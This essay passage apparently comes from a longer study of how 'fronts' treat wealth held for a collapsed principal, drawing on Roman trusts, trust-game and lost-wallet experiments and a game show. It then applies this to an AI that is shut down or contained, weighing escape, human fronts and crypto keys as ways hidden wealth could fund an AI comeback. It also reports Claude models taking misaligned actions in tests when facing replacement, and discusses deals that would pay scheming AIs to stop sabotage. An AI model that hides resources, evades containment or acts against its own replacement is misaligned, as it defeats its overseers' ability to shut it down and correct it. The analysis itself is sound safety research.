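Cicero, in *De Finibus*, describes a case he saw as a young man. Quintus Fadius Gallus named Publius Sextilius Rufus as his heir and stated in his will that he had asked Sextilius to pass the estate to Fadia, Fadius's daughter. Sextilius denied that Fadius had asked him and added that he had sworn to uphold the Voconian law and did not dare break it unless his friends thought he should. None of these friends, who included men of the highest standing, believed his denial, but none thought Fadia should get more than the law allowed. Sextilius kept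 a very large inheritance and, by this account, enjoyed it with an easy conscience.

Sextus Peducaeus faced the same choice with even less to fear, because nobody else knew that Gaius Plotius, a rich Roman knight, had asked him to pass an estate to Plotius's wife. According to Cicero, Peducaeus went to the widow of his own accord, told her of the request, and handed over the inheritance.

Cicero was arguing against the Epicureans, who held that people act for the sake of pleasure, and he picked a villain and a hero to suit his argument. Peducaeus's son was also a close friend of Cicero's. We therefore can't tell from the two stories how common each kind of heir was, but they do show how such cases come to light. People knew about Sextilius because the will recorded the request. They knew about Peducaeus only because he told the widow, and if he had kept the money instead, nobody would have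 known there was anything to steal.

Sextilius had a respectable legal reason to keep the estate, and his friends accepted it even though they thought he was lying. Interhandel and the Marcos associates also had legal arguments that would have been just as useful to a dishonest front as to a real owner.

Rome at first left these requests to the heir's conscience, but Augustus ordered the consuls to enforce some of them, reportedly in part because of glaring betrayals. The practice became so popular that a special magistrate took over the work. But heirs who now had to hand over everything gained nothing, so many refused the inheritance and the trust failed. Under Vespasian, the senate let heirs keep a quarter. Syria's new rulers reportedly offered some of Assad's tycoons about a fifth, though they were paying for surrender rather than loyalty.

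### The trust game

Economists have tested something similar in the laboratory. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarises the original experiment, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. They divided students into 32 pairs and gave each student $10. One student in each pair, the sender, could pass any part of the $10 to the receiver, a stranger in another room. The experimenters tripled whatever the sender passed, and the receiver then chose how much, if any, to return.

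The pair played only once, and neither the other students nor the experimenters could tell who had made which choice. A purely selfish receiver would return nothing, and a sender who expected this would send nothing. But 30 of the 32 senders passed something. All 32 together sent an average of $5.16 and got back slightly less.

Receivers were sharply split around that average. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve (about 43%) kept practically everything, returning a dollar or nothing. Another twelve returned more than their partner had sent, although *Reciprocal Motives* puts that number at eleven.

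The experimenters then repeated the game with new students, who first saw a report of how the earlier group behaved. Only 6 of these 24 receivers (25%) returned a dollar or nothing. The samples are small, but the change suggests that knowing what others have done can affect how people treat money entrusted to them.

Later work confirms that most people return something. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 repetitions of the experiment, with more than 23,000 participants in total. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on average, senders in the earlier experiments passed on half their money and receivers returned 37% of what was available. When the money is tripled, the sender needs a third of it back to break even, so trusting a stranger barely paid.

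Kovacs and colleagues ran their own version with 7,236 people, chosen to represent the adult populations of six rich countries. Receivers returned 34% of what they had, including their own starting money. The best predictor of how much someone returned was how much they gave, in a separate game, to a stranger who had done nothing for them, but this explained only about 10% of the differences between people. A principal choosing a front might therefore learn a little from how a candidate treats people he owes nothing.

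Unlike a receiver in the game, a front has usually made a promise, which should make him more loyal. But he also has years to persuade himself that he earned the money, while a receiver has only a few minutes to decide.

The amounts in these experiments are also tiny. The limited evidence on larger sums does not show that people become much less honest. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 repetitions, found that senders passed a smaller share when more was at stake but that receivers returned more. Johansson-Stenman, Martinsson and Mahmud (2005), in *Does Stake Size Matter in Trust Games*, used sums that were very large for rural Bangladesh. Senders there also became more cautious, but most receivers still returned a substantial fraction.

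### Lost wallets and a television jackpot

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. They gave each wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, post office, museum or similar place, said they had found it in the street, and left. Each wallet was transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

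Employees emailed the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Of 279 leading academic economists asked to predict the American results, only 29% correctly said that the rate would rise with the amount of money.

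Cohn and colleagues checked several selfish explanations. Security cameras and witnesses made no meaningful difference, and when the researchers collected a sample of the wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there. Concern for the owner explains part of the result, since employees were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet that contained a key. But the researchers think the effect of the money comes mainly from people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more cash.

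In the simple model, L, the value a front places on keeping his word, can therefore grow with the size of the fortune. For amounts that fit in a wallet, L seems to grow faster than the temptation to keep the money, but this probably stops being true well below the value of a bank or a steelworks.

There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to fronts. The wallet held an ordinary person's name and shopping list, whereas a front may be holding a dictator's loot and can tell himself that returning it would be worse than keeping it. The employees were at work, and handling lost property may have been part of their job. Reporting rates also varied between countries, from 14% to 76%. The true rate of honesty may be higher than the reporting rate, because an employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back would count as not reporting it.

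For larger sums, the best evidence comes from a British game show, *Golden Balls*. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied 574 finalists who played in pairs for jackpots averaging more than $20,000. Each finalist secretly chose to split the jackpot or steal it. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

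Overall, 53% of finalists chose to split. The rate was higher for small jackpots but levelled off at around 45% for medium and large ones. If opponents split at that rate, stealing a $20,000 jackpot earns $4,500 more on average than splitting it, and nearly half the finalists gave that up. Some may have wanted to look decent on television, and a finalist who expected the other to steal lost nothing by splitting. The finalists also talked before choosing, and van den Assem and colleagues found that a promise to split strongly predicted splitting.

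Steindling withdrew more than 10,000 times as much as the average jackpot. No experiment has involved a sum close to that, so evidence about how fronts handle fortunes has to come from real cases. Prieto and Negrín each controlled assets worth well over $100 million in today's money, and there is no evidence that either kept most of them for himself.

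## What the record implies for an AI that is shut down or contained

All the principals in the count were people, or organisations that people ran. Someone who wanted to apply the record to an AI could argue as follows:

1. An AI cannot own property in law, so people or companies would have to hold its wealth for it.
2. Shutting the AI down or containing it ends its power to reward and punish them.
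3. Fronts in that position often keep the assets or surrender them.
4. Hidden wealth would therefore be a weak base for a comeback.

Direct evidence about AI supports the first premise, and some supports the second. The third relies on analogy, because there is no public record of an AI that hid wealth through people and was then shut down.

### Whether an AI can own anything

Legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that might one day pay for their own operation. Courts look to the developer or operator instead. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers.

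Contracts have the same problem. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that an AI cannot rely directly on the legal system to enforce an agreement with a human. A front could sign a trust declaration in an AI's favour, but the AI could not use it in court, though a successor could.

The law could change. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that corporations are "non-human persons" that can already hold property and make contracts, and that the legal scholar Peter Salib would extend these rights to AIs. If a country did so, the first premise would fail there, because an AI could own its wealth openly and its lawyers could sue a front who kept it.

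For now, an AI's lack of legal status also complicates the successor's claim. Germany could claim Novum because the SED had been able to own a company. An AI cannot own property, so the money a front holds for it may belong to the front, unless the AI stole it or earned it with its developer's resources. The successor's chance of taking the assets (c in the simple model) could therefore be lower for an AI's front than for a dictator's businessman. No court seems to have decided such a case. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could allow an agent's funds themselves to be frozen or seized.

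### Truth Terminal's wallet

The best-known case of people holding money for an AI is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey started as an art project and that posts on the social network X. In 2024, people began sending it meme tokens, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes, often to publicize them. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, dates Truth Terminal's first million dollars to 20 October that year.

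According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the chatbot could only produce text and could not trade. Ayrey controlled its wallet and announced that he would transfer it to a trust or similar body. He said he would leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way to govern them.

By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token, worth $43 million on paper, as Vasileva (2025) reported in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. Nobody could have sold them all for that much, because a large sale would have crashed the price of most of the tokens. That month Ayrey privately sold 15 million units of one token, worth about $22 million at the market price, though the buyer may have paid less.

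Around the same time, Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the chatbot's wallets and intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes this as a short-term arrangement, with the eventual aim of making Truth Terminal autonomous. Lawyers were also looking for a way to assign the tokens to the chatbot without leaving Ayrey with an enormous tax bill. They probably wouldn't have worried about this if the tokens had clearly belonged to the chatbot by law.

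Ayrey disclosed what he was doing and seems to have behaved like a steward. But the case is evidence only for the first premise. Truth Terminal had not collapsed, and Ayrey ran the chatbot whose money he held, so the front had power over the principal. He also had a large audience watching him, which a secret front would not have.

More recent products mostly have the AI spend a person's money instead. IBTimes UK's *Cloudflare Builds a Browser Only AI Agents Can Use* (August 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had launched wallets that let AI agents shop with their users' funds. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends giving such agents only delegated authority, with spending caps, emergency revocation and human approval for some payments. When someone shuts down such an agent, the user still has the money and no front is involved.

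### What different kinds of shutdown do to p

Shutting down an ordinary AI agent removes its power to pay anyone. Qu and colleagues note that stopping the process or revoking its credentials is enough to halt most agents. Even an agent with its own funds stops when its host shuts it down. But a front's choice also depends on p, the chance that the AI returns to power, and p differs greatly between kinds of shutdown.

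If the developer permanently deletes every copy of an AI, p is zero, and only the value the front puts on his word can keep him faithful. But he may not be able to confirm that every copy is gone, so he might still act as if p were above zero.

Containment means the model still runs but the developer restricts what it can do. Here p is the chance that the AI escapes or that someone lifts the restrictions. A contained AI is a little like Maduro in an American jail, since it can still talk but has lost most of its means to reward or punish.

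A contained AI could also tell its developer who holds the money. Imelda Marcos named her husband's alleged fronts once she had a reason to, and an AI might do the same in return for better treatment. Redwood Research proposes paying AIs to reveal other things they might be hiding, such as security vulnerabilities they know about. The developer's records of what the AI wrote could also identify its fronts, as the papers in Marcos's palace helped investigators identify his. Either would raise c and make surrender more attractive to the front.

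The third possibility is that the AI is shut down but its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it again, are kept. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. One reason, according to *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, is that some of its Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also wants to be able to make old models available again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

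Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers and lets others apply for access. The company also gave the model a newsletter, and staff review each essay before posting it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model.

These policies deal with ordinary retirement, and Anthropic does not discuss what it would do with a model that had hidden money. They show that a shutdown need not be final, but a model that answers subscribers' questions and writes essays under supervision has no power over a front. So p may stay close to zero even if the model's weights are almost certain to survive.

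A restored model might not know who its fronts were, because it would have met them after its training, and stored weights do not normally include what a model learned from later conversations. Redwood Research similarly notes that an AI forgets negotiations by default. Unless its notes survived too, the model would have the same problem as the Tamil Tigers after most of the leaders who knew where the money was had died.

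The table uses the earlier example, in which keeping the assets is worth 80 to the front, the reward for loyalty is 5, the penalty for disloyalty is 100 and the front's word is worth 10. The values of p are invented.

| What happened to the AI | p | Value of staying faithful, compared with 80 for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy deleted | 0 | 10 |
| Shut down, with weights in storage | 0.02 | 12 |
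| Contained but still running | 0.05 | 15 |
| Shut down in one place, with a copy active elsewhere | 0.7 | 84 |

Whether the AI is deleted, stored or contained makes little difference to this front, because p is low in all three cases, but an active copy changes his choice completely.

### How well the human record carries over

The third premise fairly describes the human cases, since 13 of the 20 fronts whose choice is known kept or surrendered the assets, but the other seven are too many to ignore.

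An AI would have fewer ties to its fronts than most of these principals had. Marcos and Abacha had families who could press a claim, and Pinochet could use his own children as fronts. An AI has no relatives or school friends. Once it can no longer pay or threaten a front, only his conscience and beliefs would keep him loyal, and there may be no one left to remind him of his promise. It is an open question whether people would betray an AI more readily than a person.

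The record further supports the conclusion that hidden wealth is a weak base for a comeback, because none of the cases shows a principal returning to power with money that its fronts gave back. The White Russian and Spanish Republican funds restored neither government, and the Marcos family is not known to have had such money when it returned.

An AI might need much less money than a government in exile, so a small amount held by loyal fronts could matter more. If an AI had ten fronts, each with an independent one-in-four chance of staying loyal, it could expect to lose three-quarters of its money, but there would be a 94% chance that at least one front stayed loyal. Real fronts are not independent, because the first to confess may expose the others. Still, a developer or government that has shut down an AI could not safely assume that none of the AI's money could still be used on its behalf.

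### Objections to the argument

The front may not know that the AI has been shut down. If he dealt with it only through messages, he might follow its last instructions for weeks, and until he stopped, the shutdown would not change what he did with the money. His ignorance would probably delay his own choice about the money more than prevent it, because payments would stop, messages would go unanswered, and the shutdown of an important AI would probably be in the news.

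A front might stay unsure for longer whether an AI principal is still active, because other people can imitate its messages. Impersonating a principal known only through text would be much easier than passing someone off as the dead Tamil Tiger leader's daughter, as one faction allegedly did. The front might go on obeying an impostor, or stop believing any message.

Other copies of the AI may still be able to pay or threaten its fronts. Where they can, the argument fails, because the principal has not collapsed in the sense used here. Qu and colleagues discuss future agents that could run in several places, which would make it hard for any one company or government to stop them. They think fully self-sufficient agents of this kind could exist soon, but write that none exists yet.

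Even then, a copy may not be the same principal in practice. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses AIs that act as if they had different goals in different settings or at different times. Two copies might therefore try to use the money for different purposes, and a front could choose between them as the Spanish exiles chose between Prieto and Negrín. This is speculation, and copies of one model might cooperate far better than exiles do.

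Another objection is that software can hold assets without a person. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and the blockchain doesn't check whether the holder is human. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can create these wallets and move money without registering or identifying themselves. It lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but says researchers still need to establish which of these threats are realistic.

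The first premise therefore doesn't hold for all wealth. An AI could control cryptocurrency by holding the key, even though no court would call it the owner. If someone shuts the AI down and no other person or program has the key, the money stays where it is, so no front can steal it and nobody can spend it. If the AI later returned with the key, it could use the money without having had to trust anyone.

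Cryptocurrency is a limited substitute for a front, however. An AI that wanted land, a factory or an ordinary bank account would still need a person or company to be the legal owner. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for computing, according to Qu and colleagues, so an AI would need people least for the things it might want most. The argument from fronts therefore has little bearing on cryptocurrency.

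Believers may also stay faithful to a cause, as the exiles who held money for the White Russians and the Spanish Republic mostly did. This objection has the most historical evidence behind it. It is less clear whether an AI could inspire similar loyalty. The tokens sent to Truth Terminal show only that some people will give money to a chatbot, and many of the senders wanted publicity. Better evidence is that some AI safety researchers already think people may owe current models something, so a few fronts might feel bound to keep a promise to an AI they thought they had wronged.

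A front who is loyal to a cause might not return the money to the AI's control. If he believes that AIs deserve rights, he could give it to a campaign or to a different AI. He might think he is carrying out the original AI's wishes even if that AI would consider it a betrayal.

A front who keeps the money can still do harm with it, as Assad's cousin Rami Makhlouf may have done by recruiting fighters for himself. Someone who ended up with an AI's fortune could bribe officials, pay criminals, or build another AI for his own purposes. Disloyal fronts make a comeback by the original AI less likely, but the money may be no safer with them.

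### Foundations that would hold money for an AI

Some researchers have proposed that people openly hold money for AIs. They worry that a developer might have an AI with bad goals that is too weak to take over but could sabotage safety research or hide what it knows. Redwood Research suggests offering such an AI compensation for admitting its goals, stopping any sabotage and helping to make later AIs safe.

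The developer would donate the money, earmarked for that AI's interests, to a foundation. A board of trustees would represent the AI without doing anything illegal or dangerous to humanity. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the agreement.

By then the developer may have retired the AI or replaced it with a better model. The trustees would be in much the same position as a front after a collapse, holding money for a principal that could not reward, punish or sue them. Redwood Research admits that binding trustees by law might be hard, so it would also choose people who care about the mission. In the simple model's terms, it would rely largely on L, the value trustees place on keeping their word.

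*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, which credits the law professor Gabriel Weil with the core idea, suggests a different arrangement, in which the developer would sign contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. If the AI behaved as agreed, the developer would owe these people the compensation, and they could sue for it. Each of them would separately promise the AI to spend the money as the AI asked, but no court would enforce that promise.

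This is close to the arrangement that Roman testators used to get around the Voconian law. The AI would have to hope that its trustee kept the promise, as Peducaeus did, and didn't take the assets for himself, as Sextilius did. The main difference is that the promise to the AI would be public, so a trustee who broke it would at least risk his reputation.

Several people objected to the proposal in discussion. One argued that well-known researchers should not feel obliged to an entity that might be manipulating them. Another doubted that an AI could tell whether the developer had really signed the contracts, since the developer controls much of what the AI sees. The proposal's defender agreed that this was a big problem.

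*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes why an AI might fear losing money it has already been paid. A developer could open a bank account for an AI, transfer the promised sum and hand over the login details. The AI should still doubt the money's value unless it spends it immediately, because it has no property rights and people could take the money back with few consequences for themselves.

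The human record gives an AI some reason for this fear, but hidden fronts are an imperfect comparison for a public foundation. A public foundation can publish its accounts, and other trustees can object if one of them steals. The foundation also doesn't need to hide from the authorities, whereas secrecy stopped many of the principals in these cases from enforcing their claims. Truth Terminal's foundation is too new, and too closely tied to the chatbot's creator, to show how trustees would behave once the AI is gone.

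If fronts are likely to keep an AI's hidden wealth for themselves, that wealth is less dangerous, but the AI also has reason to doubt a promise of payment after its retirement. Legal rights for AIs would make such promises more credible, but they would also make it easier for an AI to own wealth without a front. The *Taxonomy* favours payments that an AI can verify quickly and that nobody can take back, because then the AI does not have to trust anyone to hold the money after it is shut down.
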